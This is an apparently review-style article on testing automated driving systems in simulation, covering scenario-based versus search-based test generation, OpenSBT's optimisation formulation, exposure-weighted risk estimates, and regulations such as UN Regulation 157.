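# Search-based and scenario-based testing of automated driving systems

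## How automated driving systems are tested in simulation

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a vehicle, or that perform one driving function such as automated emergency braking. Developers test these systems mostly in simulators, which are computer programs that imitate the road, the traffic and the vehicle's sensors. A simulator can produce more situations than anyone could run, so some method is needed to select the ones worth the computing time. In scenario-based testing, people choose the situations using their own expertise, regulations, accident reports or recorded traffic. Search-based testing uses an optimisation algorithm that looks for situations in which the system fails, choosing each new simulation based on the results of earlier ones.

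### The system under test

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to a car that drives itself under all conditions (Level 5). Strictly, only Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. Emergency braking, which intervenes for a moment and otherwise leaves the driver in charge, is Level 0 and counts as driver assistance. Researchers who test these systems tend to ignore the distinction. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) covers both kinds of system because the testing methods had so much in common, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses "ADS" for both in its map of 235 studies. The broad sense is more practical because many experiments on search-based testing involve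 emergency braking.

Most automated driving systems are either modular or end-to-end. A modular system is a chain of separate programs. Localisation estimates where the car is. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 25 metres ahead on the right, and prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning works out a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, is modular. An end-to-end system replaces some or all of the chain with a neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving decisions. LBC, one of the systems in the survey by Zhong and colleagues, learned to drive by imitation. Its inputs are a front-camera image and an instruction such as "turn left".

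Whether a system is modular or end-to-end matters most after a failure. In a modular system, an engineer can check the object list to see whether perception missed the pedestrian or planning braked too late, but a single end-to-end network has no such intermediate record. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave limited interpretability as one reason why industry had not yet widely adopted end-to-end models. Companies still want ways to test them, and practitioners assessed sixteen papers on the subject for *From Research to Practice* (2026), an industry review. The design matters less when choosing tests, because many methods treat the system as a black box and need only its inputs and outputs. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes a search tool of the same name that runs twelve systems of both designs through one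 interface.

The reason to test the whole driving system is that a fault in one part may not cause the car to fail. Testing the parts alone, for instance by feeding a detector thousands of images, would take fewer resources, but whether the car hits anything depends on all the parts together and on what the traffic does next. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a camera-based detector that loses the vehicle in front for one frame because of sudden glare. The tracking software downstream will very likely bridge the gap.

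### What road driving can show

The most obvious way to test an automated driving system is to drive it on the road. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, calculates how many miles that would take. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet with the same death rate would have three deaths, on average, in 275 million miles, and about a one-in-twenty chance of having none. A fleet would therefore have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death to support, at the usual 95% confidence, the claim that it is no deadlier than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take them about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles.

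Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now come close to the smaller distance. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. That is enough mileage to support a conclusion about injuries, but only after the cars are on the road. Waymo calls the figures retrospective and uses a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to release, to decide whether a new version is ready. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that changes to the software can also require new evidence.

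Even so many miles contain few dangerous moments of any one kind. Waymo lists seven pedestrian crashes with injuries, roughly one for every 39 million miles. In January 2026 one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the road-safety regulator NHTSA, the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact (quoted in Education Week, 2026). Road data cannot show what would have happened if the car had been going 25 miles an hour, or if the child had set off half a second later.

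In a simulator, an engineer can repeat a scene with changes and run many variants in parallel without putting anyone at risk. Waymo had reported more than 15 billion miles of simulated driving by 2021, according to Zhong and colleagues. But a simulator only approximates the road, and its errors can hide real failures or produce false ones.

### One run, step by step

*OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and Safin, 2023) also uses a pedestrian who steps out from a hidden position to demonstrate its open-source framework for search-based testing. In the test, an emergency-braking system controls a car driving along a straight road. Researchers call this car the ego vehicle to distinguish it from the rest of the traffic.

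Every open quantity in the scenario needs a value before the simulation can run. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and the pedestrian sets off when the car is 25 metres away. The pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres per second from behind a parked van, two metres to the side of the car's path. If the car does not brake, it reaches the pedestrian's crossing point after 1.7 seconds, when the pedestrian is in front of it. A hard stop from that speed takes about 14 metres, so the system has about 0.7 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking.

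The simulator divides the run into short time steps, say twenty per second. At each step it stores the complete state of the simulated world, including the position and speed of every object. From this state it computes what the car's sensors would register, such as a camera image. The state can include objects that are missing from the sensor data. In the first steps, for example, the pedestrian is already part of the state but doesn't appear in the camera image because the van is in the way.

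The driving system receives the sensor data, much as it would in a real car, and returns a command to steer, accelerate or brake. The simulator applies the command to its model of the vehicle, moves the pedestrian a few centimetres further, and computes the next image from the new state. If the system brakes at step ten, the car is slower at step eleven and the pedestrian looks slightly further away than if it had not braked. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's output changes its next input.

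An engineer can play recorded camera footage of real traffic to a driving system and check whether it would have braked, but the footage does not change in response. Zhong and colleagues excluded simulations built on recorded datasets from their survey because these quickly become unrealistic once the ego vehicle departs from its recorded path.

Some closed-loop tests leave out the sensors and give the driving software the true position of every object. CARLA PID and BeamNG.AI, two controllers that come with common simulators, work this way. In the pedestrian test, such a controller would receive the pedestrian's position while the van still blocked the view, so a pass would be no evidence that a car with real cameras would stop in time.

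During each run, the simulator writes a trace. In OpenSBT, the trace holds the location, orientation and velocity of each road user at every time step. Drivora's trace also includes the state of the traffic lights and the driving system's internal logs. All later evaluation of the run uses the trace, because it is the only record kept.

The first of these judgements is pass or fail, and the rule for making it is the test oracle. Even for a pedestrian crossing, the choice of rule changes the verdict. Sorokin and colleagues count a run as critical when the distance between car and pedestrian falls to zero while the car is still moving, so a run does not count if the car has stopped in time and the pedestrian then walks into it. Tang and colleagues, who test longer journeys, require the ego vehicle to reach its destination without touching another vehicle. If the rule covered only collisions,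 a car that never set off would pass. Cheng and colleagues report a similar failure in a system built on a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together), which stood still for a long time because it had mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

A car passes whether it stops with ten metres or twenty centimetres to spare, but the difference is very important when an algorithm is searching for failures. Search tools therefore compute a second result from the same trace, a fitness function that measures how close the run came to failing.

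### The simulators

Three simulators recur in the literature. CARLA is open source, offers urban, rural and highway maps, and was the simulator Lambertenghi and colleagues found most often, in 45 of the 235 studies they reviewed. Prescan is commercial, and Sorokin and colleagues used it with the car-parts maker DENSO to test an emergency-braking system. BeamNG.tech is free for non-commercial use. When Zhong and colleagues compared simulators in 2021, it had vehicles but no pedestrians, so it could not have run the emergency-braking test, which needed them.

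Results do not transfer easily between simulators. Two well-known search methods, AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, ran on LGSVL, which its developers have since discontinued. Cheng and colleagues cite the difficulty of porting these methods to another platform as a reason for building Drivora on CARLA.

### Who chooses the next test

The simulation loop runs the same way however the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point were chosen. The two families of testing differ in who or what chooses the next test.

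In scenario-based testing, the scenarios are chosen before the first run. An engineer might rebuild a crash in Santa Monica from the official report, take a second scenario from a regulation, and take a third from recorded traffic. The second scenario stays the same whether the car passes or fails the first.

Search-based testing uses simulation results to choose what to test next. If the car stopped with forty centimetres to spare, the algorithm may next try a slightly faster car or a pedestrian who sets off slightly later. If one of those runs ends closer still, the search continues from there. Zhong and colleagues sort methods by how often they use results to choose tests. Some never do, while others, including the usual evolutionary algorithms, do so after each complete simulation. A few respond at every time step, typically through an agent that moves the pedestrian or a nearby car during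 the test and is trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Random sampling is automated but ignores results, and researchers use it as the baseline that a search has to beat.

People still have to supply the scenarios for a search, and what it can find depends on how broadly they describe the situation. A user of OpenSBT provides a file that describes the crossing, names the quantities that may vary and sets a range for each. The algorithm picks values within those ranges. It will not replace the pedestrian with a cyclist, or the straight road with a bend, unless the user has made these variable. Drivora also starts from seed scenarios, which people write by hand or generate with a script.

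This dependence helps explain why authors disagree about the names. Zhong and colleagues use "scenario-based testing" for any test in a situation that testers set up on purpose, as opposed to driving in whatever traffic occurs on public roads. Most of the 32 methods they review under that title adapt their tests to earlier results. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, likewise treat search as one of three ways to generate scenarios, alongside expert knowledge and recorded data. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, asked 100 practitioners and researchers about the same three ways and let them choose more than one because teams combine them. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) calls scenario-based testing a branch of simulation-based testing and discusses search methods within it.

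Other authors use the term more narrowly. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, presents scenario-based testing as a way to define rigorous test cases that people can still read. Cheng and colleagues contrast their search-based platform with platforms that run hand-written, static scripts, but do not argue about the term.

Papers also classify reinforcement learning differently. Tang and colleagues list it among the search algorithms, while *From Research to Practice* puts it in a separate group. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) mainly distinguishes between long drives in ordinary traffic and short tests on critical scenarios. A scenario is critical if it puts the ego vehicle in danger, regardless of how the tester obtained it. The OpenSBT paper lists both "search-based software testing" and "scenario-based testing" as keywords. Both are accurate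 in the broad sense, because the tool searches within a scenario that its user supplies.

From here on, "scenario-based testing" has its narrow sense of testing on scenarios supplied by experts, rules or recorded data. In search-based testing, an optimisation algorithm picks the next test using the results of earlier ones. Reinforcement learning counts as search because the agent learns its behaviour from earlier runs against the system. Cases where an author uses "scenario-based" in the wide sense are marked.

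## Scenarios supplied in advance: the scenario-based approach

Before a simulator can run a scenario, someone has to turn an idea such as "another car cuts in" into numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguished three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario expresses it as parameters, each with a range of values and sometimes a probability distribution. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that these three levels were the most common categories in earlier surveys of the field.

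### One cut-in at three levels

A functional scenario might read: "On a straight motorway with dense traffic, a slower car in the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane, close ahead." Experts can discuss this scenario and decide whether it matters for their system, but a simulator cannot run it because "slower" and "close" have no values. A logical scenario replaces such words with ranges of values, and a concrete scenario takes one value from each range.

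| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 10–36 m/s | 16 m/s (58 km/h) |
| Other car's speed | 5–30 m/s | 8 m/s (29 km/h) |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 5–80 m | 30 m |
| Other car's sideways speed | 0.5–2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Lane width | 3.5 m | 3.5 m |
| Road surface | dry | dry |

The ranges also need a condition that the other car is slower than the ego vehicle. Otherwise a tool could pick 10 m/s for the ego vehicle and 30 m/s for the other car, and the other car would drive away.

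In the concrete test, the ego vehicle closes in at 8 metres per second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of its lane has 0.85 metres between its side and the lane marking, so it reaches the marking after 0.85 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk from 30 metres to 23.2. If neither car changed speed, they would collide 2.9 seconds later. This time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. With a starting gap of 10 metres, the time to collision would be 0.4 seconds.

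A runnable test also needs a road map, a model of each vehicle, an end point and a test oracle, and the engineer must decide what triggers the lane change. If the other car moves over at a fixed time, a cautious ego vehicle that has already slowed down will face a wider gap than the table specifies. If the other car waits until the gap is 30 metres, every system faces the same gap, but a system that stays further back may never trigger the cut-in.

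### From source to assessment

Two national research projects, PEGASUS in Germany and SAKURA in Japan, shaped how engineers organise scenario-based testing. PEGASUS aimed to replace distance-based testing with structured evidence for a final safety argument. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes distance-based testing as impractical. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) traces a widely used division of scenario-based testing into six parts to the two projects and a 2020 survey.

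For the cut-in, the source might be recorded motorway traffic. Generation turns the recordings into logical and then concrete scenarios, and a database stores them with labels such as "motorway" and "lane change". Selection picks the scenarios that fit the operational design domain, the conditions the developers designed the system for. A motorway lane-keeping system needs the cut-in but not the pedestrian crossing. Execution runs the chosen tests in a simulator or with real cars on a track. Assessment applies the test oracle to each run and uses all the results to evaluate the system.

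The database is useful only if testers can find what they need in it. Gao and colleagues used CommonRoad, an open collection that stores each scenario as a structured text file, and added labels for each scenario's location, roadside features, road users and ego vehicle. Several countries have built their own libraries. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) lists Drive Sweden and the British catalogue MUSICC. France presented its industrial library, ADScene, to a UN working party in January 2024.

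### Where the scenarios come from

Experts can describe a situation that nobody has recorded. To work systematically, they sometimes build an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. It might specify that a motorway has lanes and that a car can move only into a neighbouring lane. A program can then combine the concepts into new scenarios and reject impossible ones, but it cannot add a concept that the experts left out.

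Traffic rules supply part of the test oracle as well as the scenario. Given a rule that drivers must give way at a pedestrian crossing, the tester can include a crossing and a pedestrian, and check whether the car gives way. TARGET, one of the tools that Gao and colleagues review, uses a language model to translate such rules into a formal language and builds tests from the result.

Accident reports show which situations have already hurt people, but they seldom give exact speeds and positions for the seconds before impact. Someone has to reconstruct these details, and the difficulty of the resulting test can vary greatly with the reconstruction. SoVAR and LeGEND, also in that review, use language models to do this. Most reports also concern human drivers, whose mistakes differ from a computer's. For example, the system that stood still because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign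 made an error that few crash reports would suggest.

Recorded driving supplies both the ranges for a logical scenario and the frequency of each value. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed German motorways with drones, recording 45,000 kilometres of driving and about 5,600 complete lane changes. A program can find each moment when a car enters another's lane, then measure the gap and both speeds. Dangerous moments are rare in such recordings, as they are in road driving. Seven of the studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed reported a shortage of good data, particularly on rare but critical events.

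### Writing a scenario down

A simulator needs the scenario in a formal language. ASAM, an industry standards body, publishes two under the name OpenSCENARIO. In the older one, OpenSCENARIO XML, the engineer writes out events step by step. The cut-in file would point to a road map, place the two cars, set their speeds, and attach an action (change lane at 1 m/s sideways) to a trigger (the gap falls to 30 metres). The engineer can declare the gap as a parameter, so a tool can insert a new value for each test.

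The newer OpenSCENARIO DSL lets the engineer state conditions instead. For example, the engineer can state that the other car starts ahead in the next lane and ends ahead in the test vehicle's lane, and a tool must find speeds and paths that satisfy both conditions. One short description covers many concrete tests, but two tools can produce quite different tests from the same text.

Scenic, a programming language that Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues introduced in *Scenic* (2019), adds probabilities. If the gap is written as `Range(5, 80)`, Scenic draws a value between 5 and 80 metres, with all values equally likely. A `require` statement can specify that the other car must be slower, and Scenic discards any draw that breaks this condition. The distribution matters as much as the range, because equal probability makes a 6-metre gap as likely as a 76-metre one, although real drivers very rarely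 cut in at 6 metres.

### Choosing tests without feedback

The simplest way to choose concrete tests is to use a fixed list. Everyone runs the same tests, so the results are easy to repeat and compare. But developers who know the list can tune their system to it, and good results are then weak evidence that the system can handle a slightly different test, such as one where the gap between vehicles is two metres shorter.

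A grid covers the ranges evenly. Ten values for each of the four varying quantities in the cut-in give 10,000 combinations, which take 83 hours on one computer at half a minute each, though the condition on speed removes some of them. Two more quantities, such as road friction and the position of the sun, raise the total to a million tests and 347 days. Even this larger grid can miss faults. Ten evenly spaced gaps between 5 and 80 metres include 13.3 and 21.7 but nothing in between, so the tests would miss a fault that appears only between 15 and 20 metres.

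Testers can shrink the grid by dividing each range into classes and testing one value per class, or by combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of a few parameters at a time. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* cites earlier work that found no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage with these methods. An optimisation algorithm could also search the same ranges.

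Sampling from measured traffic produces test scenarios as often as they occur on the road. The tester has to sample quantities such as speed and gap together, because fast drivers tend to leave longer gaps and sampling the two separately would create combinations that rarely occur. But most of the resulting tests are harmless. If a system collided in 15 of every million real cut-ins, 10,000 sampled cut-ins would produce an average of 0.15 collisions.

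### From failed tests to risk on the road

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. Scenario-based tests measure the risk in a single scenario. To get from that to the average risk, an engineer needs data on how often each situation occurs in traffic (exposure data).

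Suppose the tester sorts cut-ins into bands by gap and runs an equal number of tests in each. The figures are again illustrative.

| Gap | Share of real cut-ins | Tests ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10–30 m | 5% | 0.01% |
| Over 30 m | 94.99% | 0% |

About one test in thirty fails, but that figure reflects the tester's choice of bands. The risk per kilometre is

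R = λ × (p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃),

where λ is the number of cut-ins per kilometre, p is the share of real cut-ins in a band and f is the share of tests there that end in a collision. The bracket comes to 0.0001 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.0001, or 15 collisions per million cut-ins. With one cut-in every 10 kilometres, the system would have one such collision in about 670,000 kilometres. The raw failure rate is more than 2,000 times the rate per real cut-in.

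The same arithmetic lets testers oversample dangerous cases and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Testers weight each result by the test's probability in real traffic divided by the probability with which they chose it. A third of the tests fall in the shortest band, but only one real cut-in in 10,000 does, so each failure there counts as 1/3,333 of a failure.

The result depends heavily on the share of the rarest cut-ins in the table, those with a gap under 10 metres. A recording the size of highD would contain, on average, about 0.5 such cut-ins, even if every lane change in it were a cut-in. If it contained none, the true share could still be as high as 0.05%, at 95% confidence, and at that share the estimated risk would be about four times as high. More simulation cannot reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the traffic data. The calculation also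 covers only cut-ins, and an estimate for the whole system would need every other kind of scenario, including those that nobody has thought of.

ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking, treats these unknown scenarios separately. Betschinske and colleagues report that the methods it recommends for them include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. They also assessed published ways to reduce road driving. Several had potential, but all had substantial gaps, and none could fully replace road trials.

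### What regulators require

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It applied at first up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. For cut-ins, it comes close to a logical scenario with a fixed boundary between pass and fail. The system must avoid a collision with a slower car if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is greater than

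v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The measurement applies when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

The 6 in the formula is a braking rate in metres per second squared. Braking at that rate removes the closing speed v in v/6 seconds, during which the cars come v²/12 metres closer. Dividing this distance by v gives the first term, and the remaining 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before full braking.

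In the concrete cut-in, the wheel passes that point after 1.15 seconds, when the gap is 20.8 metres and the time to collision is 2.6 seconds. This is above the limit of 1.02 seconds, so the system must avoid the collision. If the other car had started to move over at a gap of 15 metres instead of 30, the time to collision would be 0.73 seconds, and this rule would not require the system to avoid the collision. A test oracle that fails every collision is therefore stricter than the regulation.

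ISO 34502, published in 2022, is a voluntary standard for the whole scenario-based process. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it gives guidance on evaluating safety during product development and applies only to limited-access highways. It excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the interface with the driver. *SevDiff* (2026) lists two newer standards: ISO 34505 (2025), on evaluating scenarios and generating test cases, and GB/T 47025 (2026), a Chinese standard that accepts synthetic scenarios as part of the national approval process.

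The European Union has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In 2022, the European Commission set parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses them. An amendment adds requirements for automated parking, including safety validation through selected scenarios.

The UN's general rules for automated driving give manufacturers more freedom. In 2020, Balcombe expected that manufacturers would have to simulate every relevant scenario in a database, perhaps a common international one. DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's directorate, likewise described a UN plan for a scenario catalogue to validate each safety requirement. The text that a UN forum approved in June 2026 relies instead on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release. Japan's representative told the forum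 that these mattered more than strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Under these rules, a manufacturer must describe how it selects scenarios to cover the reasonably foreseeable situations that the system will meet. Official guidance on this was still a draft at the end of 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027. One proposal, the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and total number of scenarios, but drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for sample size. A companion proposal would have assessors judge coverage by the operating environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, and states that none of these is enough alone. The drafters also abandoned an attempt to write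 guidance on criticality analysis because they could not agree. Two manufacturers could therefore test similar systems on different sets of scenarios and both gain approval, if the authorities accept their reasons.

The June vote, reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), covered two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval and was not yet in force at the end of 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. The second is a Global Technical Regulation under a treaty that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a favourable vote establishes such a regulation, but each signatory must then begin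 its own process to adopt all or part of it into national law.

### Who writes the scenarios

For all these procedures, somebody must be able to name the situations in advance. In the cut-in table, the engineer specified a dry road and left out the sun, worn lane markings and a second car changing lanes at the same moment. Passing every test in the table would not show how the system handles any of these omitted conditions. DGITM (2025) faced this problem because its finite list of scenarios could defeat the aim of covering as many possibilities as possible. It therefore listed only functional scenarios, each broad enough to represent many tests, and considered more than collisions between two vehicles.

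Language models can be used to write some of the scenarios. Song and colleagues found 91 studies that apply generative AI to the testing of automated driving systems, mainly to create, alter, reconstruct or interpret scenarios. Common problems included poor handling of under-represented data, which is a serious weakness when the aim is to find rare situations.

PlannerForge (2026) covers all six parts of the process, more than most such tools do. A user types a request such as "Munich intersection with light traffic, focus on a turning truck", and the language model extracts the city, road types, traffic density, vehicle mix and duration. Ordinary software then downloads a street map and fills it with simulated traffic, so the model does not have to place each vehicle. The system under test is a motion planner.

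Gao and colleagues compared PlannerForge with Scenario Factory 2.0, a rule-based generator, on 200 requests across 50 cities. PlannerForge produced 193 scenarios that ran, while Scenario Factory produced 144, but PlannerForge took about ten times as long per scenario. Its scenarios contained 92–96% of the requested cities, roads and vehicles. The planner under test collided in 20.0% of PlannerForge's scenarios and 6.1% of Scenario Factory's. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Scenario Factory accepts only a city as input, so users cannot request details such as a turning truck.

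The language model also made it easier to find an existing scenario. Its first result satisfied the request in 92.0% of cases, compared with 67.5% for a keyword search. The model helps much less if an engineer is willing to look through the first five results, which included a suitable scenario in 96.5% of cases with the model and 86.0% with the keyword search. The keyword search took less than a hundredth of a second, while the model took 21.6 seconds.

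PlannerForge's clearest gain was in editing scenarios. From Words to Collisions, an earlier tool, has a language model write vehicle coordinates directly, and only 31% of its edited scenarios were physically possible. PlannerForge passes each edit through a traffic simulator, which raised the figure to at least 94% for every type of edit. When the researchers chained all the steps together, 165 of 200 requests completed with a commercial model and 156 with an open one, each taking roughly two minutes. These figures count scenarios that ran without errors, which may still test nothing of interest.

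Using language models shifts some of the work from writing scenario files to writing prompts and software that checks the output. With a bare prompt, the best model for finding scenarios returned five suitable ones for 18% of requests. Detailed instructions on the format and reasoning steps raised this to 88%, but adding reasoning steps worsened the results of models with built-in reasoning, in one case lowering the score from 65% to 40%. The models' output also contained made-up labels and references to vehicles that did not exist, so the software has to check and run the output before accepting it.

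Another reason for caution about the 20% collision rate is that the other vehicles in PlannerForge follow fixed paths and do not react to the ego vehicle. A driver approaching from behind would normally brake if the car in front slowed down, but these vehicles do not, so some of the collisions may not be the planner's fault. The tests also leave out cameras and perception, so they would miss a failure to see the truck. The user still had to think of asking for a turning truck.

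## Test generation as an optimisation problem, worked through in OpenSBT

PlannerForge's user had to think of the turning truck before the tool could build a test around it. Search-based testing also starts from a logical scenario, but treats choosing values within the scenario's ranges as an optimisation problem.

### The problem in symbols

*Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) defines a search-based testing problem by five elements:

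P = (S, D, F, O, SO)

The table applies this definition to the pedestrian crossing that Sorokin and colleagues published with OpenSBT.

| Symbol | Meaning | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| S | System under test | An emergency-braking system |
| D | Search space, a subset of ℝⁿ | Pedestrian's speed 0.5–3 m/s, ego vehicle's speed 1–22 m/s, starting distance 0–60 m |
| F | Fitness vector, a function from D to ℝᵐ | Smallest distance between car and pedestrian, and the car's speed at that moment |
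| O | Test oracle, a function from ℝᵐ to {0, 1} | 1 (fail) if the distance is 0 and the speed is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| SO | Search objective | Tests with a small distance and a high speed |

The starting distance is how far away the car is when the pedestrian sets off. With three open quantities, n is 3, and a test is a point such as x = (1.5, 15, 25). The fitness vector has two entries, so m is 2. No formula gives F(x), so the tool has to run one simulation for each x and measure the distance and speed in the trace.

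In this definition the oracle receives only the fitness values. If the car swerves onto the pavement and misses the pedestrian by two metres, the run passes, because neither value measures the swerve. An engineer who wants to catch such runs has to add a third entry to F.

With two objectives, the search also needs a rule for which of two tests is better, meaning more dangerous. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. A collision at 6 m/s, with fitness values (0, 6), dominates a run in which the car stops five metres short, with values (5, 0). A car that passes 30 centimetres in front of the pedestrian at 20 m/s has values (0.3, 20), which are worse than the collision's on distance but better on speed, so neither test dominates the other. If no other test dominates them, both belong to the Pareto front, although only the collision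 is a failure.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses a wider definition, in which x can be a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step. In the pedestrian crossing, the tool fixes all three values before the run starts.

### Four different goals

"Finding failures" can mean several things, and a method that suits one of them may do badly at another.

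| Goal | What the search has to deliver |
|---|---|
| Worst case | The test in D with the most extreme fitness value |
| Any failure | One x in D with O(F(x)) = 1 |
| All failures | The failure region {x ∈ D : O(F(x)) = 1} |
| Probability of failure | ∫ O(F(x)) p(x) dx over D, where p(x) describes how often x occurs in traffic |

An ordinary optimiser searches for the worst case, which is of little use in this search space. Suppose a car is travelling at 22 m/s and is 16 metres away when a pedestrian two metres to the side of its path runs out at 3 m/s. Even if the car braked immediately at 8 m/s², it would hit the pedestrian at about 15 m/s. The worst tests in D are of this kind. No system could pass them, so they reveal nothing about the braking system.

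Corso and colleagues use "falsification" to mean the search for any failure. One failing run shows that the system breaks the requirement in the simulator, so the search can stop there. If the search finds no failure, the system may still have faults, although confidence grows with the number of tests. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods for tending to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe.

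A developer repairing the system needs to know about every kind of failure. Suppose the braking fails at high speed because the camera detects pedestrians too late, and at walking pace because the software ignores slow obstacles. A hundred high-speed collisions would not expose the fault at walking pace.

The number of failures is a poor measure of how much of the failure region a search has reached. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested an emergency-braking system on the same three quantities and sorted the failures into groups of similar runs. An ordinary search in a detailed simulator found 76 failures on average in three hours and covered 60% of the groups. A search that replaced some simulations with a learned model's predictions found 164 failures but covered only 11% of the groups.

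The probability of failure depends on p(x), the exposure data that scenario-based testers take from recorded traffic. Neither D nor F contains this data. The share of failing tests in a search cannot replace it, because the algorithm is designed to return to the places where the car failed. In the braking experiments, with the same driving software and ranges, 20% of tests failed in the ordinary search and 60% failed with SimFusion, a tool that divides the tests between a fast simulator and a detailed one. Corso and colleagues list another goal, finding the most likely failure, which also requires p(x).

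### What a grid would cost

The usual argument for search is that a grid grows quickly with each added parameter, as it did for the cut-in. With 20 values for each of its three parameters, the pedestrian crossing needs 20³ = 8,000 tests, which take 667 hours on one computer at five minutes each. With ten parameters, the grid has about ten trillion tests and would take 97 million years. An evolutionary search that runs 50 tests in each of 20 generations, or rounds, needs 1,000 tests, which take about 83 hours regardless of the number of parameters.

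However, 1,000 runs cover much less of a larger space. In ten dimensions, a grid with only two values per parameter has 1,024 tests. The search can succeed with so few runs only if the fitness values guide it towards failures. A thousand random tests would also take 83 hours, so the calculation is a reason to avoid grids, but it doesn't show whether a search beats random sampling.

Five minutes per test is also near the slow end of what researchers have measured. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for a braking test in CARLA and 320 seconds for a motorway test in BeamNG.tech. At 30 seconds per test, the 8,000-test grid takes 67 hours. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati ran a larger grid for a valet-parking system, with 25 values for each of three parameters. Its 15,625 runs took about 43 hours, or ten seconds each. With three parameters and a fast simulator, a grid is practical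 and covers the failure region more evenly than a search does. The case for search is strongest with more parameters or a slow simulator.

The grid is also easier to run in parallel. All 8,000 runs could start at once on enough machines, whereas a search of this kind must evaluate one generation before choosing the next. With 50 computers and five-minute tests, 20 generations take at least 100 minutes, and more computers would not shorten that.

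### The parts of OpenSBT

OpenSBT is a set of Python classes built on pymoo, a general library for optimisation with several objectives. Sorokin and colleagues wrote it because earlier tools required particular components. S-TaLiRo, for example, accepts only systems modelled in the engineering program Simulink, and SafeBench works only with CARLA. In OpenSBT, each component has its own class, so a user can replace one and keep the others.

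The `Simulator` class connects the tool to the simulator and the driving system. It receives a list of concrete scenarios, which allows the tests of one generation to run in parallel, and returns a trace for each scenario. The CARLA version queues the tests, and several copies of the simulator each take the next one when they become free.

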